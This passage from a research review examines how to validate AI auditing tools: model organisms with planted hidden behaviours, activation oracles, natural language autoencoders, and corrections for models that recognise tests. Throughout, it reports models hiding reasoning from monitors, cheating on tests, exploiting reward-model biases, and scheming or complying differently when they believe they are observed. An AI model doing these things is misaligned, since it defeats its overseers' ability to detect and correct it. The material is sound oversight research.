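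3. Measure how often each organism shows the behaviour with and without its trigger, and adjust the training until the rates roughly match.
4. Compare each organism with its base model on knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations. Repair or exclude damaged organisms before running the tool, under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Tune the tool on organisms from some training methods and test it on organisms from others.
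6. Report a separate result for each method and base model, along with the strength of the behaviour and the validation scores.

Separate results for each type of organism matter because an overall average depends on which organisms the builder included. On the *Lottery*'s figures, the verbalizer would average 41.1% on a suite of directly trained organisms, and about 23% on a suite split evenly between those and students of DPO-trained organisms. Neither figure estimates the tool's success on natural behaviours, because nobody knows which mixture resembles them. The lowest of the separate results is at least a warning about how badly the tool can do.

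An organism can pass the checks in step 4 and still be unrealistic. Wang et al. and Arcadia Alignment both warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. A builder could train organisms to score well on knowledge and naturalness but leave some other trace that nobody measured.

### What failure on an easy test shows

Zhong and colleagues argue that simplified organisms can be useful tests without being realistic, because a tool that struggles with Pando's short rules and labelled facts is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. Success on Pando would guarantee little about how well the tool audits real models.

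The argument depends on the tool doing at least as well on the organism as on a real model. The October results cast doubt on this for the logit lens. Pando's rules are simple, but its models were damaged, and the damage may have made the logit lens perform worse. A commercial model would have more complicated behaviour and better general ability, so the tool could do better or worse on it. There is less doubt about the SAE method, because Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between its results and recovery from damage. Pando's negative result for that method is therefore about as strong as before. The logit lens comparison is worth repeating on the retrained models.

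An audit tool's failure is more informative when the model organism has passed the validation checks. OLMo's cake model with integrated DPO did about as well as the original OLMo on knowledge and conversation, and the judge could barely distinguish its reasoning from the original's. No words related to cakes showed up in its activation differences. Yet integrated DPO organisms were among the hardest for the verbalizer, even when the original model was available for comparison. The kinds of damage measured can't explain that failure, but the models' small size might, since a verbalizer built for a larger model could perform better.

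Success on some organisms is also stronger evidence than success on others. Arcadia Alignment suggests that people testing a countermeasure may want organisms close to the worst case, because these give a conservative estimate of how well it works. A tool that found behaviours in the students of DPO-trained organisms would have passed a harder test than one that found them only in narrowly fine-tuned models. It would still need testing on strategic concealment, because a planted behaviour such as a fondness for Italian food doesn't involve any.

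Validators can also test tools on behaviours that arose without being planted and that people have confirmed by other means, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests. Missing such a behaviour would count against a tool, and nobody would first have to show that a planted behaviour resembles a real one. But these cases are a skewed sample, because they include only behaviours that existing methods could find.

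## Tools that depend on the inspected model's own words or weights

Developers find some unplanted misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but this evidence is written by the system under test. The text can omit something that affected the answer or include a reason that didn't, so a validator needs another way to check whether it reflects the model's computation. Many tools that read activations have a related weakness, because researchers build them from a copy of the model they are meant to inspect.

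### Written reasoning as evidence

Comparing a model's answers with and without a suspected cause can show that its written output leaves that cause out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. In some runs, the model's instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, but never mentioned the reward. However, the result changed with small details of the prompt and apparently doesn't replicate on the public version of the model.

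A validator can do the same with any factor that is easy to add or remove. The validator runs the model with and without the factor, checks whether the answer changes, and then looks for the factor in the written reasoning. This method catches only omissions of factors that someone thought to vary.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this unprompted. In a simulation of internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, but if the flags relied on written reasoning, some of that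 drop could be due to Astra's reasoning revealing less.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times. The safety experts in Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought, and reading activations is an obvious candidate.

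### Training an activation oracle

An activation oracle is an activation verbalizer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs as follows:

1. Copy the model to be inspected and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapter.
2. Run the original model on a text and record its activations a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through its layers.
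3. Give the copy a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded activation and a question, such as whether the text is positive. Early in the copy's own processing, add the recorded activation v to the copy's activation h at the placeholder.
4. Train the adapter to produce the answer, which the researchers already know.

The addition in step 3 follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h, so the oracle can't use any information that was in the length of v.

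The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions the model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. This last kind needs no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

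Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

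A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free-form text instead of answering a question. Its verbalizer turns an activation into text, and its reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both parts start as copies of the inspected model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Opus passages of text and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes a description z of an activation h, the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ, and the verbalizer receives the reward

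−‖h − ĥ‖²

Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce the same error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its first-stage behaviour, which helps keep the text readable. The training does not check whether a description is true.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gets a score of 0 and perfect reconstruction gets a score of 1. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second 0.6 to 0.8.

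### Why a shared starting point matters

Researchers start from a copy of the inspected model because the directions in a model's activations have meanings particular to that model, and a copy can already use them. But the copy also has the model's knowledge and mistakes. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested oracles that shared all their weights with the inspected model except the adapters. If an activation is hard to read, such an oracle can fill the gap with whatever the inspected model would be likely to say. NLAs also depend on Claude Opus 4.5, whose guesses about a model's thoughts set the initial style of the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

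Their most impressive audit result illustrates the problem. They gave an auditing agent an NLA for the Claude model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional reward-model biases. The NLA let the agent find the root cause without seeing any training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a case of known reward-model biases.

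However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the biases and could have supplied the phrase itself. The result is still evidence that the inspected model had learned about the biases, because the copy's knowledge came from that model, but it is weaker evidence that the model was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe. A validator could run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of Claude without the planted objective. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the verbalizer would be the likely source.

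### Answers that were already in the text

A verbalizer can also get an answer right by working out what the input text was and answering from general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the same questions to a model that saw only the text. The questions covered six subjects, such as which currency a country uses. On activations from a Llama model, the trained verbalizer answered 64% correctly on average, and so did an ordinary Llama model with only the text. For Ministral, another open model, the verbalizer averaged 61% and the model with only the text averaged 68%.

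Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the verbalizer on most subjects. The original benchmark therefore can't show that a verbalizer extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text.

For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, then asked questions about those people to a verbalizer that had not been trained on the biographies. When each person's details fitted the associations of their name, the verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the details were shuffled among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled details, the verbalizer matched the original, stereotypical answers better than the ones that model had learned. With invented names and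 invented details, it got nothing right in any of six categories.

They also reversed the setup by teaching invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the inspected model. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but the trained one gave the invented answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the category. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because the expanded dataset used here had at most ten possible answers per category. The earlier failures may also be partly due to the activations. In a related experiment, a simple probe recovered only 18% to 38% of the invented facts, so the facts may be hard to find with any tool.

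Secret-word tests avoid much of this problem, since the word is in neither the prompt nor the model's reply. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used released NLAs to describe how a secret-keeping model's activations differ from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. The most useful positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same whatever the secret. The NLAs had also been trained on the original models, which had never learned the secrets. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can get information from activations that it could not get from the text or its own weights, at least for single words that fine-tuning has added.

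### False claims about the input

Claims about the input are the easiest to check because the validator has the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example from Qwen, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

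The same descriptions were informative in other ways. A second language model that saw only the description classified the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time and picked its true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A reader could still learn from the invented names that the text was about somebody's real name.

The figure of 76% to 93% could overstate how much of what an NLA writes about a model's thinking is false, because a correct statement that the model is planning a particular rhyme would count as unsupported if the rhyme wasn't yet in the text. But if the claims people can check are so often wrong, people have little reason to trust the ones they can't check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes and on claims that recur at several nearby positions, because both are more often true. They tested this advice only on claims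 about the input.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation, the invention of unsupported details, grew as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and the confabulation index also included writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims on Claude models. Neither study found that better reconstruction reduced the problem.

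One reason may be that the reward ignores some correct information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows this down to left or right is useful, but the average of those two directions is zero, so the reconstructor has no better single guess than before. In general, the lowest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In the example, μ is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 in both cases and the verbalizer gains nothing by being right.

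Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation as well as the description, so ruling out up and down improves the estimate. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, while confabulation grew less and there were fewer writing defects. It is only a partial remedy, because the reward still doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

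### Accurate reconstruction

A description can allow good reconstruction and still be wrong in a detail that matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from telling true accounts of it from false ones. The experiment used the autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the winner was the description whose activation was closest to the real one.

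Descriptions of the right activation beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model change one claim in each description, for example by replacing a question about trademarks with one about copyright. The original beat the altered version in only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The 95% interval, about 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. A plausible explanation is that the training reward compares the reconstruction with one activation and doesn't test whether the description rules out a false alternative.

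The problem with the 60.2% figure is that Denamganaï assumes the NLA's original description is true. The checkpoint was built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for that model were unsupported or contradicted. If the claims were false that often before they were edited, most comparisons would have been between two false claims. A judge that always recognized the true claim, and guessed when both were false, would average only about 54%. The draft covers one checkpoint and 35 altered descriptions, so it doesn't establish how well a reconstructor can tell true claims from false ones.

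Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the same ability by deleting claims. On average, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Together, the two studies give good reason not to treat a high FVE as a measure of accuracy.

The descriptions could also contain a code that only the reconstructor can decode. This seems less of a worry at present, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little damage.

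### Claims about the model's processing

Auditors mostly want to know what a model is planning or why it gave an answer, and they can't determine either from the input text. They can instead change a claim in the tool's description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time. Also, adding a vector made from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

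The even-number experiment is less open to that objection. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of the model's information about even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random vector had less effect. The edit didn't mention choosing an odd number, so the result is better evidence that the descriptions captured something the model used. An edit about an unrelated subject would be a stricter control than a random vector.

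Another option is to check a tool's findings with one that works differently. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE component contributed to an output, supported this account. The graph doesn't use the verbalizer, so it wouldn't repeat anything the verbalizer made up.

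### Behaviours that aren't there

A verbalizer that names the right secret for most models could still name secrets that don't exist. Random networks, clean models and models with a different secret help validators measure how often this happens. Blasi Núñez and colleagues had 20 secret-keeping models for each original model. If one model's secret is "moon", the other 19 are negative controls, and a validator can count how often the verbalizer names "moon" for those models.

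The count has to match how auditors will use the tool. Blasi Núñez and colleagues sampled four descriptions of each activation, and reading all four raises an auditor's chance of seeing a wrong word as well as the right one. If a particular wrong word appeared in 5% of single descriptions, it would appear in at least one of four independent descriptions 18.5% of the time.

Hidden behaviours are harder to count than words, because a description can hint at many of them. On a task of identifying misalignment from fine-tuning, the NLAs beat a black-box baseline but did worse than the best methods for comparing models.

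The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included a convincing specificity check. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the NLA's output mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the explanation without relying on the NLA.

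How an auditor questions a tool also affects the risk of false findings. An activation oracle asked "Is the user Russian?" can guess from the question alone, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has no such cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of the oracles they trained by about 10% in either direction.

### How much confidence to place in an answer

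An oracle gives a plain-text answer even when it has little information to base it on. A confidence score would help if it were calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to produce such a score, using four oracles and the secret-word test. They asked three questions about each combination of 100 prompts and 20 secret words, giving 6,000 samples per oracle and method. The oracles answered between 17% and 65% of the samples correctly.

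| Method | Source of the confidence score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Relative probability of each of 20 listed words | Highest accuracy, and best at separating right answers from wrong ones |
| Agreement | Share of 20 sampled answers that give the same word | Best calibrated when the oracle writes freely |
| Answer probability | Probability of the words in a single answer | As good as agreement after adjustment on labelled examples |
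| Label scoring | Probability of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
| Stated confidence | A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | No useful signal on any oracle |

In one example, the secret word was "blue", and an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Estimating confidence from agreement between samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. The oracle's stated confidence was higher on average when its answer was wrong.

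All four oracles ranked the methods similarly, so the result about stated confidence is fairly strong for this task. The exact calibration is less certain because the 6,000 samples cover only 20 words and so are far from independent. It may also not carry over to hidden goals.

Forced choice is also difficult to use in a real audit. The auditor needs a list that contains the right answer, and the method picks a word from the list even if the model has no secret. A validator would have to run it on models without secrets to measure its confidence when every option is wrong. Agreement needs no list, but an oracle with a consistent bias can give the same wrong answer 20 times.

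### Concepts that a verbalizer fails to report

A verbalizer's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that some specially trained oracles often failed to name particular concepts. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the secret word 94% of the time, but the affected oracles named it only 35% of the time. They could often still name other words, and a probe could still detect the secret word inside them, so the information had reached them.

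The study covered one small model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that concealed their word more strictly. Still, it shows that a good average over many concepts doesn't rule out a gap in one of them. Validators therefore need to test the exact oracle that auditors will use, report its results for each concept separately, and repeat the test whenever the oracle is retrained.

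An oracle can also miss something because it reads the wrong layer. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles named the secret word 41% of the time when given activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% of the time when given activations from halfway through. In the audit of the Claude model with the hidden objective, an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models that connected them.

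An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply one to every position in a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of longer conversations therefore have to choose positions and may miss the important ones. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for an implanted backdoor, although it is unclear how often this happens.

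### A verbalizer from another model family

A verbalizer from a different model family would share no weights with the inspected model and would probably make fewer of the same mistakes, though models trained on similar text can still share misconceptions. But it would also have to learn what the inspected model's activations mean.

Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations. It answered about 8% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 61% for a Llama verbalizer reading the same layer. Ministral could answer 68% of these questions from the text alone, so it had the knowledge but couldn't get enough from the activations to use it. The comparison covered only one pair of small models and one layer, and more varied training, like that of Karvonen and colleagues, might narrow the gap. For now, the loss of access seems to outweigh the gain in independence,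 because a tool that is right about 8% of the time can't confirm or correct much, even if its errors are unrelated to the model's.

An earlier version of the same model is a better starting point when one exists. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models and then used them on fine-tuned ones. Such an oracle can interpret the fine-tuned model's activations because they are similar to the original's, but it hasn't learned any secret that the fine-tuning added, so it can't supply the secret from memory. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that released NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned models, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model. The earlier version still shares every error the model had before fine-tuning. If a behaviour arose during the original training, there may be no earlier version that lacks it and can still describe activations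 in words.

Models from other families are already useful once a description exists. Lek and colleagues had a DeepSeek model answer questions using only the descriptions, a test that needs no access to activations. It can show that a description is uninformative, but it can't recover anything the verbalizer left out.

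## Correcting for models that recognise a test

A behavioural test avoids the difficulties of reading activations because it only has to record what the model did. Suppose a company tests a model for sabotage with an error-free grader, and runs the test enough times that chance hardly affects the result. The measured sabotage rate is then accurate for the settings in the test, but the rate in ordinary use could be far higher if the model recognises that it is being tested.

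Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. It distorts a result only if the model acts on it, and many models may not. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complied with requests when it believed it was being observed and how often it complied when it did not.

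### A gap that an average can't reveal

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the distortion the Evaluation Differential, or ED. For a given behaviour it is

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate in test-like settings and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in settings that resemble ordinary use. The setting includes the system prompt, the format of the request, the available tools and any other clue to the model's situation. The scoring rule has to treat identical answers identically in both settings, or a grader that is stricter with test transcripts will create a difference by itself.

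An average over both settings can't reveal the ED, and the proof needs only two imaginary models. One shows the behaviour every time in tests and never in use. The other shows it half the time in both. If half the cases come from each setting, the averages are

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½

The models have the same average, but the ED is 1 for one and 0 for the other. More runs would only estimate that average more precisely. An ordinary benchmark doesn't even measure the average, because it samples only test-like settings, which gives only P_T.

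In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims it will scheme in at most 10% of cases in use. If the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model exceeds the limit despite passing the test. The claim fails whenever the ED is below the test rate minus the limit, which is −5 points here.

A model would have to recognise most of the tests to produce a gap of 20 points. If recognition is the only cause of the gap, the model recognises a share r of the tests, and the unrecognised tests resemble ordinary use, then the rate of scheming in use can't exceed P_T/(1 − r). It reaches that maximum if the model never schemes in a test it recognises. With a test result of 5%, the rate in use could reach 25% only if the model recognised at least 80% of the tests, and could pass the 10% limit only if it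 recognised more than half. If it recognised 16%, the rate in use could be at most about 6%. An evaluator who knew r could therefore calculate the highest possible rate in use, but r is difficult to measure.

### Measuring recognition that a model doesn't mention

Evaluators usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This count can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Asking afterwards may overstate recognition, since the question prompts the model to look for clues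 it didn't use while answering.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, offer a third way to measure whether a model recognises a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and under 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

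These percentages depend on an arbitrary counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions. If the descriptions were independent, flagging 0.6% of them would produce a figure of 26%. The rule can also produce a figure that is too low. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA figure was below the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion, partly because 50 tokens from a long response often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

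Nobody has ground truth for what the model believed, so they checked whether the readings moved in the expected direction:

- Readings were above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, seven of which had no spoken awareness. Among 50 internal programming sessions, the NLA flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.
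- Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the readings up or down as expected on all six tests tried.

The steering check is the weakest of these. The researchers added a direction associated with testing to the activations that the NLA then described, so the descriptions might have mentioned testing whether or not the model had recognised a test. The verbalizer is also a copy of the model and can recognise the same benchmarks. The grader counted the description "Consistent with swebench task format" as showing awareness, but the verbalizer could have recognised the format itself. The comparison with real use is still good evidence that the readings contain information about test settings, but 26% is not an estimate of r.

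### Experiments that change awareness

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in standard tests but made the model more aware of its situation. When OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed that awareness, the trained model behaved covertly substantially more often, so part of the apparent improvement depended on the model recognising the test. The experiment doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the scenario is still contrived even when the model stops reasoning about being tested.

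Anthropic instead intervened on the model's activations, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes. It used pairs of prompts, one describing the assistant as being tested and the other describing it as having a conversation. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gave a direction associated with testing. Anthropic built four such directions from different wordings and reduced each at every layer while the model took its tests. For comparison, it did the same with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

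Only the "testing versus conversation" direction had much effect in the automated audits. Reducing it made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. Helping users with misuse and following harmful system prompts increased most, while self-preservation and unprompted deception increased less. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero, as did sycophancy and helping to deceive users. Scores on two sets of biology questions didn't change, which gave no sign that the model had been hiding knowledge.

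Three of the four directions did little, which fits Noël's finding that a probe for evaluation awareness depends heavily on the wording of its prompts. Their weak effect also makes the near-zero results less reassuring, because the suppression may not have worked well. In the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, but an activation oracle still detected fairly high rates of unspoken awareness. The oracle's results also seem to conflict with the NLA's. Before steering, with both tools using 50 tokens per transcript on the same test, the oracle gave very high rates, while the NLA gave a rate below that of spoken awareness.

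Suppressing test awareness can also have no effect because the model showed little awareness to begin with. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B both towards and away from awareness. Before steering, words suggesting awareness appeared in only 0.8% of cases. Reducing awareness hardly changed the model's self-preservation score, but increasing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. An experiment that only reduced awareness would have suggested that awareness had no effect on this model. The effect does look small in other models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which inserting or removing statements of awareness barely changed the answers of open reasoning models.

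### What else the intervention changes

Anthropic offers another explanation for the increase in misuse. Claude may recognise suspicious requests partly by wondering whether they are tests, and it may do this with real users too. If so, suppressing the habit would make the model look worse than it is in real use.

The intervention could also weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this in the open reasoning model QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons (individual units inside a layer) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same reasoning, then fixed 5,000 of them at their average for the other sentences. This cut the rate at which QwQ and several versions of another model mentioned being tested from 12.6–51.8% to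 at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

QwQ also refused fewer harmful requests, even in answers where it hadn't mentioned a test. The loss of written remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. To find out how much was a direct effect, Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention while protecting refusal. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and let r̂ be a vector of length 1 in the direction associated with refusal. The protected version makes the change

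Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r̂) r̂

which is Δ without the part that lies along r̂. Spoken awareness stayed low, and about half of the lost refusals returned. If the shares add up, roughly 40% of the drop remains, which could come from unspoken awareness or from some other overlap with refusal.

Feng and colleagues also used a probe to check that unspoken awareness had fallen, but that evidence is weaker. In a version with 30,000 neurons, the probe's score before any reasoning fell by 1.98. It fell by 1.07 with random neurons, so more than half of the fall could come from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

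The result affects how to read the Opus 4.6 experiment. Anthropic's directions about trains show that the increase in misuse wasn't just a general disturbance from steering, but there is no reason to expect those directions to overlap with refusal. A model with weaker refusal would also help with misuse and follow harmful instructions more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether Claude misbehaved more because it didn't suspect a test or because the steering weakened its refusals. Anthropic could probably run a protected version, since it already had the refusal directions it used in the biology tests.

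Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished two kinds of spoken awareness: remarks that the user was testing the model's ability, and remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about ability. An intervention that removed only those remarks would reduce total awareness but leave the remarks about boundaries, which are the ones that affect safety.

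### Testing the awareness detectors

To check that an intervention worked, researchers need a detector of awareness, and to check the detector they need cases in which they know whether the model was aware. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such cases with a model organism. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When the symbol appears in the final answer, it labels that case as one of unspoken awareness.

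The researchers built ten linear probes, 22 Jacobian lens readings and several activation oracles using the original model, which had not learned what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. This is a poor result for tools that developers already use, though the researchers did not test NLAs.

The label also has a validity problem. When the prompt only identified the organism as one of the fictional models, it used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling it that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. The organism clearly uses the symbol in response to the idea of evaluation, but without that hint it mostly marks exam questions. A detector of suspicion in safety tests would need an organism that uses the symbol in those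 tests too.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Until a detector passes such a test, evaluators can learn more from the pattern of results across several controls than from any single reading.

| Control | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Random directions or neurons, matched in size and layer | Awareness from general disturbance |
| The same intervention with refusal protected | Awareness from a direct effect on refusal |
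| Steering towards awareness as well as away from it | No effect from too little awareness to suppress |
| The same intervention on real requests where the model shows no suspicion | Awareness from anything else the intervention changes |
| Removing test cues from the text, compared with a rewrite that keeps them | Awareness from sensitivity to wording |
| A second detector that works differently | Successful suppression from silence about tests |

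The control on real requests should be used more often. Suppose suppression makes a model comply with harmful requests 12 percentage points more often in tests, and 9 points more often in real conversations where it had shown no suspicion of being tested. Only the 3-point difference would be evidence of an effect specific to tests. The comparison would also help assess Anthropic's alternative explanation if it included real attempts at misuse.

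Evaluators should also measure behaviours unrelated to testing, because steering can change them too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers one behaviour at several strengths and estimates how quickly each other behaviour changes as the strength increases. Conversely, in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering with sycophancy-related features raised measured test awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features, so a change in awareness is poor evidence of which internal feature caused it.

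Rewriting a test's text avoids interfering with the model's activations, but it can change a task's difficulty as well as its realism. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used rewritten prompts and harmless controls on 37 open models to separate awareness from prompt format, and reports that the signals of awareness persisted after the rewriting.

### Tests that continue real work

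An evaluator can also try to build tests that don't look like tests. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) starts with public records of real programming sessions. Another language model picks a natural point to cut each session. From there, an auditing model writes the user's next messages and the results of any commands, steering the work towards a situation of interest. The judge scores only what the tested model does after the cut.

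The experiment combined 100 sessions with three situations and three models, giving 900 audits. To measure realism, a judge compared transcripts with 30 other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. The judge picked the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and audits that the same auditor built from scratch only 29%. The realism check used 90 audits but only ten sessions, and 92% of the variation was between sessions, so the effective sample is close to ten. The 95% interval for the difference between the continued and original sessions was still narrow, from −4.0 to +1.5 percentage points.

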